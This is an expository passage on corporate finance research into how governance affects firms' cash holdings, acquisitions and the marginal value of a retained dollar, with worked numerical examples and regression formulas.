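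Researchers have therefore looked for changes that came from outside the firm. Yun (2009) used the 1995 Delaware court rulings that upheld poison pills. Firms afterwards held more cash relative to their credit lines, which suggests that managers who feel safer from takeover keep a bigger reserve. Heron and Lie (2015), however, found no evidence that the rulings changed how companies used poison pills or what the pills achieved. If the rulings did not make managers safer, something else must explain the shift toward cash.

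Faleye (2004) studied proxy fights, in which dissident shareholders ask the others to vote against management. Firms with excess cash were more likely to face one, and they reduced their cash afterwards. This shows that some investors thought managers were keeping too much cash and got part of it out, as Kerkorian did at Chrysler, but it does not show that such managers are common.

Lie and Yang have the best US test of a governance change imposed on firms from outside. After the corporate scandals of the early 2000s, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, meaning directors with no significant ties to the company. Companies whose boards were less than half independent in 2001 had to add independent directors, while the rest already complied. Lie and Yang compared the two groups before and after the change, using 951 firms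 from 1996 to 2009. The firms that had to change their boards raised their cash ratio by 11.7% more than the others did.

Part of the extra cash came from lower spending on acquisitions. The stock market reacted better to the deals the new boards approved than to earlier deals, so the boards had probably rejected the worst ones. Directors who were more cautious than insiders might also have built up cash, but caution would not so easily explain the better market reaction. The effect on cash was larger at firms that outsiders could easily get information about. At firms that outsiders found hard to understand, dividends rose instead. Lie and Yang suggest that directors who cannot judge individual projects press the firm to pay out cash.

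Cash rose at firms whose managers came under closer supervision. This agrees with Harford and colleagues but conflicts with the evidence from China and from cross-country comparisons.

### How better governance can raise or lower cash

Couzoff, Banerjee and Pawlina (2020), in *Effectiveness of Monitoring, Managerial Entrenchment, and Corporate Cash Holdings*, offer an explanation of the conflict. In their model a selfish manager decides how much to pay out. Shareholders can protect themselves in two ways. They can monitor the manager, which limits how much he diverts, or they can dismiss him, which costs them something. Over a short time *dt*, the firm's cash *C* changes by

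dC = dY + (r − λ − θ)C dt + dI − dU.

Here *dY* is the cash the business brings in, *dI* is money raised from outside, *dU* is what the firm pays out, and *r* is the return investors could earn elsewhere. Cash earns *λ* less than *r* because of taxes and the low yield on liquid assets, and the manager diverts a further fraction *θ* of it each year for his own benefit. Because his gain, *θC*, grows with the cash balance, *C*, he keeps as much cash as he can without losing his job.

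Changes that help shareholders can either lower or raise a firm's cash holdings, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the manager wastes 2% of the firm's cash every year, shareholders discount future losses at 10%, and replacing him would cost them $20 million. If the firm holds $100 million in cash, he wastes $2 million a year, and if that continues indefinitely, the loss is worth $20 million today. Shareholders will put up with him as long as the balance is below $100 million, so he pays out anything above that. If a change in the law halves the cost of replacing him to $10 million, shareholders will tolerate him only up to a balance of $50 million, and cash falls. If better auditing instead halves the waste to 1% a year and the cost of replacing him stays at $20 million, the loss reaches that amount only when the balance reaches $200 million, and cash rises.

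The model fits several of the findings. Independent directors monitor managers, and cash rose when firms had to add them. Laws that strengthen shareholders' rights make managers easier to remove, and firms in countries with such laws hold less cash. But the model does not fit the findings on takeover defences. These defences make managers harder to replace, which in the model should raise cash, but Harford and colleagues found that firms with more of them held less.

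Their explanation is that these managers spend the money. In the model of Couzoff and colleagues, a manager diverts a small, steady share of the cash and so wants a large balance. A manager who wants to run a bigger company wants cash only to pay for the next purchase. If managers of this second type were common among US firms with many takeover defences, those firms would hold little cash and would have made many recent acquisitions. Cash levels alone cannot confirm this, because a well-run firm that pays out everything it does not need also holds little cash, so the evidence has to come from how firms use the money.

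### Eleven companies with a windfall

Firms that have a lot of cash differ from other firms in ways that also affect their spending. *What do firms do with cash windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) avoids this problem by studying companies that won large sums in lawsuits, a source of cash unrelated to their prospects.

The study started with 110 companies that had won or lost legal awards between 1980 and 1986, according to the indexes of two newspapers. It first excluded every case in which the lawsuit might have changed the company's opportunities, for instance by restraining an active competitor or involving a product that the company still sold. Of the 34 that remained, it kept the 18 whose awards were about as large as a year's operating income or larger. Two of these lacked the necessary filings and five had lost their cases, so the final sample had eleven companies.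 Four had sued the telephone company AT&T over its past market practices. The largest award was the $2.3 billion, after taxes and fees, that the oil company Pennzoil got from Texaco.

The median award was worth 22% of the winner's assets. Most of these companies probably had few good uses for the money, since their median market-to-book ratio was only 0.52. Managers who served the shareholders would have returned most of it to them.

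| Use of the award | Median, as a share of the award |
|---|---|
| Rise in yearly capital investment | 6% |
| Acquisitions, from the award year to three years later | 101% |
| Rise in dividends | 0% |
| Share buybacks over the same period | 29% |
| Rise in long-term debt | 15% |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the column does not add up to 100%. The debt figure means that the typical company borrowed more after it received the money.

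The acquisitions often had little to do with the companies' existing business. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a credit collection business, and got rid of two of its three new businesses within two years. UNC Resources moved from uranium mining into pilot training and turbine repair. The companies mostly bought back shares from large outside shareholders who might have challenged the managers, and seldom from shareholders in general. Howell, which made car parts, bought out several relatives of its founder and a company it had sued. In the same period its chief executive, the founder's son, raised his stake from 30% to 53%.

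Some companies had better reasons to spend the money. Several used the award to shut down money-losing operations, which takes cash for severance and cleanup. The cleanup at UNC's mines and uranium plants cost about 54% of its award. Jamesbury, which made mechanical equipment, built a factory for new products. On news of the award, its market value rose by more than the award, as one would expect of a company that had lacked the money for a good project.

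Blanchard and colleagues compared each company's value three years later with what it would have been if the company had put its research, investment and acquisition money into an account that paid 10%. By that standard, the median company lost $31 million. Under two other assumptions about what it takes to maintain a company's value, the median loss was $20 million and close to zero, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The calculation also covers everything the companies invested, only part of which was funded by the award.

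The oddest result is that three companies that made no significant acquisitions all merged with other companies within three years. Blanchard and colleagues infer that a pile of cash attracts buyers, while a collection of unrelated businesses does not. If so, a manager who wants to stay in charge has a reason to spend the money badly, even if he would rather keep it. This would explain why managers spend quickly in the US, where hostile bids are a real danger. It explains less well why firms with many takeover defences spend the fastest, since their managers have the least to fear from a bidder.

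The study's eleven companies are too few to support a general estimate, and nine of them had a market-to-book ratio well below one. A young firm with good projects might use a windfall differently. But the money came from lawsuits over old products and broken contracts, so better prospects can't explain the acquisitions.

### Acquisitions by cash-rich firms

*Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions* (Harford 1999) examines the same question in a much larger sample of 487 acquisitions from 1977 to 1993. Cash-rich companies were more likely than others to attempt an acquisition and to buy outside their own industry, and their targets were less likely to attract rival bidders. When cash-rich companies announced a bid, their shares lost seven cents of value for each dollar of excess cash. Operating performance fell more than expected after the merger.

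The full loss may be more than seven cents, because investors who already expect a cash-rich company to make a bad purchase will have marked down its shares before the announcement. Oler (2007), in *Does acquirer cash level predict post-acquisition returns?*, found that the more cash a buyer had, the worse its shares did after the deal, so investors had also been slow to recognise the damage.

But low returns need not mean that the cash caused a bad deal. In *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions*, Lie and Liu (2018) found that announcement returns fell with the buyer's cash only when the buyer paid at least partly in its own shares. Their explanation resembles Myers and Majluf's argument about selling shares. When a company could have paid cash but uses its shares instead, investors suspect that its managers think the shares are overpriced, and they lower the price. If the harm came from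 managers spending cash, as in Jensen's theory, the penalty should be at least as large in all-cash deals. Lie and Liu found no penalty in those deals, and they reject the common belief that cash leads companies into value-destroying acquisitions.

The overvaluation argument can explain the fall in share prices that Harford found, and perhaps the later fall that Oler found. It is less able to explain the worse operating performance that both report. Changes since Harford's sample ended may explain some of the disagreement. Lie and Liu note that companies have since built up more cash and made more acquisitions, which should make waste more common, while closer scrutiny and reforms such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 should have made it rarer. *Cash-rich Acquirers Do Not Make Bad Acquisitions* also challenges the earlier view, while acknowledging that most of the older literature supports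 it.

Lie and Yang's results on independent directors are clearer evidence that some acquisitions were wasteful. But they concern who supervised the managers, and provide little evidence about whether the firms had a lot of cash to begin with.

### How fast excess cash disappears and what it earns

Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith took every firm with positive excess cash in some year and recorded how much of it remained in each of the next five years. Three years later, 78% of the firms still had some excess cash. The median firm used up almost 30% of its excess within five years. Firms with more takeover defences than the median firm used up over half of theirs, while firms with fewer defences kept most of what they had. Firms with small blockholdings also used up more of their excess than firms with large ones, but the difference was smaller.

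Other evidence suggests that weakly governed firms hoard cash instead. A study summarised by CFA Institute (2016) used changes in takeover law and court rulings to identify firms whose managers had become harder to remove. Those firms were slower to adjust their cash when it was high, though not when it was low, which is consistent with hoarding. But the study relies partly on the Delaware rulings that Heron and Lie found ineffective, while Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith rely on an index that tracks actual takeovers poorly. It is hard to trust either result much without better measures of how secure managers are.

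Fast spending is no problem if the money goes into good projects. To find out whether it did, Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith took the firms whose excess cash had fallen over the year and looked at their return on assets, meaning operating income divided by all assets other than cash. They fitted an equation of the form

return = a × X + b × (X × G) + other terms,

where *X* is the firm's excess cash at the start of the year as a share of its sales, and *G* is 1 for well governed firms and 0 for poorly governed ones. The other terms include the firm's size and its return in the previous year. With blockholders as the measure of governance, *a* was −0.11 and *b* was +0.09. Among all the firms with positive excess cash, the median excess was 14% of sales. A poorly governed firm that started with that much and drew it down would have a return about 1.5 percentage points lower than a similar firm with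 almost no excess. At a well governed firm the difference would be about 0.3 points, which chance could explain. Takeover defences gave a similar result.

Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith conclude that poorly governed firms put the money into assets that earn little. This is less certain because the ratio in their test excludes cash from assets but includes whatever a firm buys with it. A firm with $500 million of non-cash assets that earn $100 million a year has a return of 20%. If it spends $100 million of cash on a business that earns $12 million a year, its return drops to 18.7%, even if 12% is more than its shareholders could have earned elsewhere. If it had used the $100 million to buy back shares, the return would have stayed at 20%. The test could therefore favour well governed firms simply because they paid out more of their excess cash, whether or not poorly governed firms chose bad investments.

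The other problem is that the researchers measured a firm's return in the same year that its excess cash fell. A firm that makes a large loss uses up cash and reports a low return in the same year, without misusing any money. Including the previous year's return in the equation does not control for a loss that begins in the current year. This matters if firms often lose excess cash through losses.

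Harford and colleagues studied the same question with similar measures of governance and found weaker effects on profit. Firms with both excess cash and weak shareholder rights had lower profits and valuations, but there was only limited evidence that excess cash strengthened the link between governance and profit. An earlier version of their paper, *Corporate Governance and Firm Cash Holdings* (Harford, Mansi and Maxwell, 2007), suggests that investors expect poorly governed firms to lose value in other ways, such as by overpaying for acquisitions. If a company pays $150 million for a business worth $100 million, the buyer's shareholders lose $50 million even though the business earns as much as it did before.

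Their results on the types of spending are clearer. Firms with excess cash made more acquisitions, and this link was stronger where shareholder rights were weak. Weakly governed firms also increased their capital spending more, especially when they had excess cash. They returned money to shareholders through buybacks rather than higher dividends, which investors would expect to continue.

Research spending, by contrast, was lower in firms with weak shareholder rights, and Lie and Yang found that it rose when independent directors gained a majority. Accounting rules may explain this. A company has to deduct research spending from its profits at once, but it spreads the cost of a new factory over many years. Managers who want good earnings this year may therefore cut research while they spend freely on buildings and takeovers. Poor supervision can thus lead the same firm to spend too little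 on some things and too much on others, so its cash could rise or fall overall.

### Losses, research and large reserves

Among firms in general, excess cash seems to have little effect on what managers spend. Opler and colleagues found that firms with excess cash spent only slightly more on new projects and acquisitions than other firms did, and that the effect on payouts to shareholders was also small. Operating losses were the main reason for large changes in a firm's excess cash.

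The finding that excess cash ends up covering losses is a serious objection to the theory that managers cannot resist spending, because covering losses is what the precautionary motive says the cash is for. But losses use up cash whether or not the business is worth saving, so the finding doesn't show that the cash was well used. If a business has no future, every year that managers keep it running on saved cash costs shareholders money, even though no acquisition or large project appears in the accounts. Several of the windfall companies had operations like this and closed them only after their awards arrived.

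Opler and colleagues also looked at the average firm with excess cash between 1971 and 1994, without separating well governed firms from poorly governed ones. If most firms behave well, a minority that spends badly would barely change the average. Harford and colleagues found the increases in acquisitions and capital spending among firms with both excess cash and weak shareholder rights, so both results can be true.

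Mikkelson and Partch (2003), in *Do Persistent Large Cash Reserves Hinder Performance?*, studied firms that had held more than a quarter of their assets in cash for five years. In the following years, these firms' operating performance was at least as good as that of firms of similar size in the same industry, and of firms whose characteristics made them equally likely to hold a lot of cash. The firms with large reserves also invested more, particularly in research, and grew faster. Their boards and share ownership were not unusual, and differences in these did not explain why some of them did better than others.

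This is good evidence that a large reserve need not harm a company, but weaker evidence about managers in general, because of how the sample was selected. A firm that lost money for several years would have run its reserve down, and a manager who bought a competitor in the second year would probably have fallen below the threshold. Mikkelson and Partch therefore chose firms whose managers had already kept a large reserve for five years. Company A could qualify for their sample if it kept its $300 million in Treasury bills long enough, but Company B could not.

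Managers can also hoard cash without any selfish motive. Amy Dittmar, who wrote the study of excess cash with Mahrt-Smith, later examined the careers of chief executives. In CPA Practice Advisor's *Why Some Companies Overhold Cash Reserves* (2013), she explained that managers who once worked for a firm in financial difficulty become more cautious and overestimate how much cash they need. They hold more than shareholders would like, but don't plan to waste it. A stronger board might persuade them to pay some of it out.

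### What a cash balance can reveal

A firm's cash balance is the money left after its past spending. Managers with a large balance can spend it without raising more from lenders or investors, but the balance alone does not show whether they are saving for a factory, protecting their jobs or waiting to buy an unrelated business. If they have held a large balance for many years, they are probably not impulsive spenders, but they may be depriving shareholders of money that the firm will never need.

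A small balance is even harder to interpret, because it is normal both at firms that pay out all their spare cash and at firms that have just wasted it. A shareholder needs the cash-flow statement to tell them apart, since it lists dividends, buybacks, acquisitions and capital spending separately. If two firms each used up $200 million of excess cash, one may have paid it all out to shareholders while the other bought a company in an unrelated business. The acquisition deserves more scrutiny, particularly if the firm's managers are hard to remove.

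A firm's measured cash balance can also change when managers have spent nothing. *The Savings of Corporate Giants*, by Darmouni and Mota, examines the financial assets of the largest nonfinancial firms. Over about a decade, the value of these firms' bonds grew to at least equal that of their cash-like assets, mainly because they bought so many corporate bonds. If a firm moves $10 billion from Treasury bills into long-term bonds, its reported cash falls by up to $10 billion. A researcher who tracks only cash would count that as rapid spending, although the managers could sell the bonds and have the money back within days.

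Accounts show how much a firm paid for an acquisition, but they take years to show whether it overpaid. Shareholders have to value the firm's remaining cash before then, so they guess how managers will use it, and that guess affects what they will pay for the shares today.

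## What a retained dollar is worth and how it is estimated

Economists use the marginal value of cash to summarize what shareholders expect from a firm's cash. It is the change in the total market value of the firm's shares when the firm holds one more dollar and nothing else about it changes. If the shares together gain 80 cents, the marginal value is $0.80.

The condition that nothing else changes is hard to meet in practice. A firm that has a good year ends it with more cash and a higher share price, but the price rises mostly because investors now expect more good years. The marginal value of cash is the value of an extra dollar received by chance, which would not change those expectations.

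### Marginal, average and excess cash

Suppose a firm's business would be worth $500 million if it had no cash. The first dollar of cash is worth $1.30 to its shareholders, because without it the firm would struggle to pay its suppliers. Each further dollar is worth slightly less, and once the firm has $100 million, another dollar is worth $0.80. If the value falls steadily in between, the following figures are all correct.

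- The marginal value of cash is $0.80.
- The whole $100 million is worth $105 million, so the average value of a dollar is $1.05.
- If the firm's normal cash is $60 million, its excess cash is the last $40 million. That is worth $36 million, or $0.90 per dollar.
- The firm as a whole is worth $605 million.

Whether this firm should pay out its last million depends on the marginal value. The payout would reduce the value of its shares by about $800,000, and shareholders would receive $1 million before tax, so they would gain as long as the tax was less than $200,000. An adviser who looked only at the average value of $1.05 per dollar would tell the firm to keep the money.

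### The same dollar in two companies

A start-up is halfway through testing a medical device and has almost run out of money. Nobody will invest until the results are in. An extra dollar is worth $1.60 to its shareholders, because each dollar it still needs to finish the tests would add that much to the value of its shares.

An envelope maker has a profitable factory, plenty of cash and no new project worth starting. Its managers put an extra dollar into Treasury bills and later pay it out as a dividend. Shareholders owe 15% tax on the dividend, so the dollar is worth $0.85 to them even though the managers have done nothing wrong.

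Suppose investors expect these managers to spend half of any new dollar on hotels, where each dollar buys assets worth only 60 cents. The half in Treasury bills is worth 50 cents and the half in hotels 30 cents, for a total of 80 cents before tax and 68 cents after. Tax accounts for 15 of the missing 32 cents. The other 17 cents are the governance discount, the part of the gap between a dollar and its market value that is due to expected misuse by managers. The share price reflects only the 68 cents, so an investor who wants to know the governance discount has to estimate the rest of the gap separately.

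A retained dollar can be worth more to the same firm at some times than at others. *A Unified Theory of Tobin's q, Corporate Investment, Financing, and Risk Management* (Bolton, Chen and Wang, 2009) presents a model in which the value of one more dollar rises as the firm's cash runs low.

### How high and how low the value can go

The limits on the marginal value of cash depend on what a firm would do with one more dollar. Faulkender and Wang (2006), in *Corporate Financial Policy and the Value of Cash*, sorted firms on this basis. Halford, McConnell and colleagues (2020), in *Existing Methods Provide Unreliable Estimates of the Marginal Value of Cash*, added agency costs to the argument and worked out what the limits should be for listed US companies.

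A firm that is already selling shares to raise money loses a fraction *c* of the proceeds to bankers' fees and to the fall in its share price when it announces the sale. To end up with $1, it has to sell shares worth 1/(1 − *c*) dollars. A retained dollar lets it avoid selling those shares, so that dollar is worth 1/(1 − *c*) dollars to its existing shareholders. If raising money cost nothing, the dollar would be worth exactly $1.00. When listed US companies sell new shares, the cost averages 6–8% of the amount sold, and at 8% the dollar is worth about $1.09. Borrowing costs only about 1.5%, which gives $1.02.

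The quality of a firm's managers doesn't affect this figure. Managers who waste a tenth of every project carry out the same projects with or without the extra dollar, so they waste the same amount.

If a firm that pays out cash paid out the extra dollar today, its shareholders would keep 1 − *t*, where *t* is the tax they owe on it. If the firm instead invested the dollar for ten years at the return its shareholders could have earned themselves, it would have more to pay out, but the tax would take the same share. The payout would still be worth 1 − *t* in today's money, or less once the firm had paid tax on its interest. A firm that served its shareholders would stop paying out if a dollar were worth more inside it, so 1 − *t* is the most a retained dollar can be worth. With a 15% tax, that is $0.85.

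Between these lies a firm with a project that is worth more than a dividend but not enough to justify the cost of outside money. An extra dollar goes into that project and is worth

(1 + v)(1 − a)(1 − t),

where *v* is the project's profit per dollar and *a* is the share that managers waste. A project that returns 20% after allowing for risk, with 5% waste and a 15% tax, makes the dollar worth about $0.97.

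| What the firm does | Use of one more dollar | Value to shareholders | Benchmark for US firms | Effect of better governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises outside money | Replaces a dollar from outside | 1/(1 − c) | $1.00 to $1.09 | None |
| Neither raises money nor pays out | Funds a project that the firm would have skipped | Between 1 − t and 1/(1 − c) | Above $0.85 | Raises the value |
| Pays cash out | Adds to payouts, or to waste | At most 1 − t | $0.85 or less | Raises the value, up to 1 − t |

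Halford and colleagues note that Christopher Hennessy and Toni Whited reached similar limits in 2005 using a model of how much firms should borrow, which makes the limits more credible.

### Low and high values that have innocent causes

A marginal value of $0.85 can therefore be normal for a mature, well-run company, but the figure depends heavily on the tax rate. Between 1972 and 2017, the top US tax rate on dividends ranged from 15% to 70%. At 70%, a dollar that the firm would eventually pay out as a dividend to a top-rate taxpayer was worth 30 cents, however well the firm was run. The top rate on buybacks ranged only from 15% to 28%, and it applies only to the shareholder's gain. At 15%, someone who paid $8 for a share and sells it back for $10 owes 30 cents, or 3% of the payout. A pension fund usually owes nothing. Because nobody knows exactly which of these investors sets the share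 price, $0.85 is a rough benchmark.

In *The Marginal Value of Cash: Structural Estimates*, Dasgupta, Li and Li (2022) calculate that a 20% tax on payouts would lower the average marginal value of cash across companies by about 15%. Firms in their sample paid dividends or bought back shares in 77% of firm-years.

Debt can also make a retained dollar worth less than a dollar to shareholders, even if managers waste nothing. Suppose a firm owes its lenders $100 million next year, when its assets are equally likely to be worth $60 million or $160 million. If it holds an extra dollar, the lenders get it in the bad case and the shareholders get it in the good case. Ignoring tax and interest, the dollar is worth 50 cents to the shareholders. Faulkender and Wang treated firms like this as a separate group, and the limits in the table do not apply to that group.

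A retained dollar can be worth well over $1.09 at some firms because part of the cost of raising money is fixed. Suppose raising money costs $2 million plus 5% of the amount raised, and a firm lacks the $3 million it needs for a project worth $4.5 million. Raising the money would cost $2.15 million, which is more than the $1.5 million profit, so the firm drops the project. If it finds $3 million of its own, each of those dollars is worth $1.50, although the percentage cost of outside money is only 5%. This situation seems to be rare among larger listed companies. Dasgupta and colleagues found only 48 of 14,283 firm-years in which a firm neither raised money nor paid any out.

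The table does not allow for firms that raise outside money and pay out cash in the same year. Dasgupta and colleagues cite research by Joan Farre-Mensa, Roni Michaely and Martin Schmalz, who found that over 40% of the firms that pay out cash do this. Such a firm's benchmark is up to $1.09 if it counts as raising money and at most $0.85 if it counts as paying out. Dasgupta and colleagues use the higher value, arguing that a firm would not pay for outside money while paying out cash unless the payout had some benefit to match the cost.

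The marginal value of a firm's cash can also rise when the firm becomes less valuable. Suppose a firm has a project worth $1.15 for each dollar invested, and raising outside money costs 8% of the amount raised. The firm gives up shares worth about $1.09 for each dollar it receives after costs, so it gains about 6 cents per dollar invested and values one more dollar of its own at $1.09. If the cost rises to 20%, it would have to give up shares worth $1.25 for each dollar, so it drops the project and its shareholders lose the 6-cent gain. One more dollar of its own would then fund part of the project, so the marginal value of cash rises to $1.15.

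### Comparing the market values of firms

The older way to estimate the marginal value of cash is to compare firms at the same date and see whether those with more cash have higher market values. Pinkowitz and Williamson (2002), in *What is a Dollar Worth?*, began with a newspaper report from April 2001 that several technology companies had more cash than the market value of their shares and debt. They adapted a regression that Eugene Fama and Kenneth French had published in 1998, which in outline is

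M/A = a + b × (C/A) + other terms.

*M* is the market value of the firm's shares plus the accounting value of its debt, *A* is its total assets and *C* is its cash. *M/A* is the market-to-book ratio. A firm's accounts record a dollar of cash at a dollar, so Pinkowitz and Williamson read *b* as the market value of one more dollar of cash.

The other terms are meant to account for everything else that makes a firm valuable. They include its earnings, research spending, interest payments and dividends, and the changes in each over the previous two years and the next two. They also include the growth of its non-cash assets and the later change in its market value. The future changes stand in for the growth investors expected at the time.

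Pinkowitz and Williamson used a sample of 84,534 firm-years between 1962 and 1997, running the regression separately for each year and averaging the results. They estimated that shareholders valued a dollar of cash at $1.25, with a standard error of about 9 cents. When they added past and future changes in cash to the regression, the estimate was $1.19. They concluded that a marginal dollar was worth about $1.20.

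An average of $1.25 is hard to reconcile with the limits above. It would mean that the typical listed company loses 20% of any money it raises, more than twice the usual cost of a share sale. The estimate is imprecise, however, and two standard errors below it is about $1.06, so it does not clearly exceed the upper limit. The method can also overstate the value of cash. Firms with excellent prospects tend to keep a lot of cash to pay for them, and investors value those firms highly because of the prospects. If the other terms in the regression don't fully capture those prospects, the estimated value of cash will include some of their effect.

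Pinkowitz and Williamson also acknowledged that a single value for a dollar of cash makes sense only under certain assumptions about how much cash firms want. If firms have a target, a dollar is worth more to a firm below its target than to one above it. The estimate then holds only if firms are on average at their targets, or if the past and future changes in cash account for how far they are from them. Firms close only part of this gap each year, so many must be above or below any target they have.

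The differences between groups of firms are more informative than the average. Pinkowitz and Williamson's estimates ranged from $0.26 to $2.38. A dollar of cash was worth more than a dollar at firms with fast-growing sales and less than a dollar at firms with slow-growing sales. This held in all six versions of the test, including some that allowed fast-growing firms to have a higher market value for reasons other than cash. Cash was also worth more at firms that reported research spending, invested heavily or paid no dividends. It was worth less at firms whose investment varied little from year to year, which can plan their funding in advance, and at firms close to financial distress, where part of it would go to the lenders.

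The start-up and the envelope maker would produce this pattern. Pinkowitz and Williamson attributed the low value of cash at slow-growing firms to investors' expectation that it would be wasted, as Jensen's theory predicts. Taxes on payouts would also lower the value, because slow-growing firms are the most likely to pay out their cash. Pinkowitz and Williamson found that estimated tax rates had little effect on the value of cash, but the payout tax that matters is the one owed by whichever investor sets the share price, which is hard to observe.

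### Faulkender and Wang's regression

Comparing a share's price with its price a year earlier avoids some of these problems, because a firm's lasting advantages are already reflected in the earlier price. Faulkender and Wang asked whether shares did better in years when the firm's cash rose, and most later studies use their method.

1. Take the return on a company's shares over its financial year. Subtract the return on a benchmark portfolio of companies of similar size and with a similar ratio of accounting value to market value. The difference is the share's excess return, the part that general movements among similar shares do not explain.
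2. Measure the change in the company's cash over the same year, and divide it by the market value of its shares at the start of the year.
3. Do the same for other things that may have changed along with cash. These are earnings, non-cash assets, research spending, interest and dividends.
4. Include the money the firm raised from outside, net of what it repaid or spent on buybacks, the cash it started with, and its debt as a share of its debt plus the market value of its shares.
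5. Regress the excess return on all of these, and on two extra terms in which the change in cash is multiplied by the starting cash and by the debt ratio.

In symbols, the regression is

r − R = g₀ + g₁(ΔC/M) + g₂(C/M)(ΔC/M) + g₃L(ΔC/M) + other terms.

Here *r* is the share's return, *R* is the benchmark's, *ΔC* is the change in cash, *C* is the cash at the start of the year and *L* is the debt ratio. *M* now stands for the market value of the shares at the start of the year, excluding debt.

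Both sides of the equation are divided by the same market value, so the coefficients on cash can be read in dollars. Suppose a company's shares are worth $500 million and its cash rises by $10 million, or 2% of that value. If that increase alone makes the shares beat their benchmark by 1.88%, they have gained an extra $9.4 million, so each added dollar of cash was worth $0.94.

The method works best when the rise in cash is a surprise. If investors knew in January that a software company would add $10 million in cash by December, the January share price would already reflect it, and the price would not move when the cash arrived. Using the raw change in cash assumes that most of the change was unexpected. The other terms are meant to remove the effect of news that comes with the cash, such as a rise in earnings. The main dispute about the method is whether they remove enough of it.

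The terms that multiply the change in cash let its value differ between firms. Adding up the parts that involve *ΔC* gives

marginal value of cash = g₁ + g₂(C/M) + g₃L.

On its own, g₁ is the value of a dollar at an imaginary firm with no cash and no debt.

### The average, and how it changes with cash and debt

The average marginal value in Faulkender and Wang's sample was $0.94, and Dasgupta and colleagues calculate from the published regressions that it ranged from $0.45 to $1.15 across the groups of firms. Ross, Ross and Ross (2022), in *Cash-Hedged Stock Returns*, ran the regression again on US listed companies from 1978 to 2020 and got similar results. Their coefficients were 1.285 for the change in cash, −0.789 for the term with starting cash and −1.061 for the term with debt. The average firm started the year with cash equal to 16.2% of its market value and had a debt ratio of 20.1%.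 Its marginal value of cash was therefore

1.285 − 0.789 × 0.162 − 1.061 × 0.201 = $0.94.

A retained dollar is worth about $1.29 to shareholders of a firm with no cash or debt. For the average firm, it is worth 13 cents less because the firm already has cash and another 21 cents less because it has debt, which leaves about $0.95. The same formula gives values for other firms.

| Starting cash, as a share of market value | No debt | Debt ratio of 20.1% | Debt ratio of 40% |
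|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.25 | $1.03 | $0.82 |
| 16.2% | $1.16 | $0.94 | $0.73 |
| 50% | $0.89 | $0.68 | $0.47 |

Each extra ten percentage points of cash lowers the value of the next dollar by about 8 cents, and each extra ten points of debt lowers it by about 11 cents. At a firm with average cash and a debt ratio of 40%, the next dollar is worth $0.73. That is well under $0.85, but the lenders' claim on the firm's cash could explain the difference without any misuse of the cash. At a firm with half its market value in cash and no debt, the next dollar is worth $0.89, as one would expect if the firm will pay out most of the cash and its shareholders will owe tax on it.

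The formula is linear, so it is least reliable for extreme firms, such as the technology companies of 2001. For a debt-free firm, it puts the marginal value of cash at zero when cash equals 163% of market value, and below zero when cash is higher.

Ross and colleagues also calculated the average value of each dollar of cash a firm holds. Because the marginal value falls steadily as cash grows, the average is the marginal value at half the firm's starting cash. Putting half of 16.2% into the formula gives $1.01. So a typical firm's cash is worth about its book value, even though one more dollar is worth 94 cents.

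The average value was higher when they gave large companies more weight, and it rose from $1.08 in January 2020 to $1.12 that November. They link the rise to the rush for cash during the pandemic. But their formula uses the same coefficients every year, so the result can rise only if cash or debt falls relative to market value, or if companies with lower ratios count for more in the average. Firms were adding cash and drawing on bank loans in 2020, which would have lowered the result. The rise must therefore have come from share prices, particularly those of large companies with little debt.

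Faulkender and Wang also found that cash was worth less at firms with better access to capital markets, which can raise money at lower cost, and at firms that paid out more through dividends than through buybacks, which are usually taxed more lightly. Pinkowitz and Williamson, however, found that access to capital markets made no difference once they allowed for growth prospects. Both studies have to infer access from features such as size and dividends. A firm that pays no dividend may be short of money or may have better uses for it, so the disagreement is partly about how to interpret those features.

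The effect of existing cash is also less settled than the table suggests. Dasgupta and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of a firm with a self-interested manager to data on 2,028 companies. In the 2022 draft of their paper, an extra dollar was worth more at firms with more cash, because firms that expected to need outside money had saved the most. In the version published in *Management Science*, an extra dollar is worth less at firms with large cash holdings.

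An average of $0.94 is weak evidence of how well managers behave. If two-fifths of firms raise outside money and value a dollar at $1.05, and the rest pay cash out and value it at $0.85, the average is $0.93 even if no manager misuses cash. Faulkender and Wang therefore also estimated the value separately for firms grouped by interest coverage, which is profit relative to interest payments, and by the market-to-book ratio of their industry. A firm with low coverage in an industry with a high ratio probably needs outside money, and one with high coverage in an industry with a low ratio probably pays cash out. If both are low, extra cash probably goes to the lenders. According to Halford and colleagues, almost all later studies skipped this step.

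To look for a governance discount, researchers add a term to the regression, the change in cash multiplied by a measure of governance. Its coefficient is the difference in the value of a dollar between well and poorly governed firms that have the same cash and debt. It isolates the effect of governance only if the two groups are also alike in their taxes, prospects and need for outside money.

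## How much weak governance lowers the value of cash

The best-known estimates come from Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith, who added a governance term to Faulkender and Wang's regression and ran it on data from 1,958 listed US firms for 1990 to 2003. In the version published in 2007, they estimate that a dollar of cash in a poorly governed firm is worth $0.42 to $0.88. The lower figure is for firms with many takeover defences, and the higher is for firms with small institutional blockholdings or none.

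They add that good governance approximately doubles the value of a dollar held by a poorly governed firm. Their 2005 draft has more detail, and its figures for poorly governed firms are within four cents of the published ones. In the draft, a dollar was worth $0.38 at firms with many takeover defences and $1.54 at firms with few, a gap of $1.16. When they measured governance by blockholdings, the gap was only $0.36, with a dollar worth $0.87 at poorly governed firms and $1.23 at well governed ones.

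Governance cannot explain all of either gap. At a mature firm that wastes nothing, a retained dollar is worth about $0.85 if shareholders owe 15% tax on payouts, so a value of $0.88 is no sign of misuse. Congress cut the top dividend rate to 15% only in 2003, so the benchmark is lower for most of these years. A value of $0.42, however, means that shareholders expect managers to waste about half the dollar. A value of $1.54 is too high for a well-run firm with normal access to finance, because it would mean that the firm loses 35 cents of every dollar it raises from outside, when a share sale usually costs 6–8%. The median firm in the sample had about $1 billion in sales, so the fixed costs of raising money are unlikely to explain the figure. The $1.54 probably also reflects something other than governance that the well-governed firms have in common.

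### Takeover defences and blockholders in the United States

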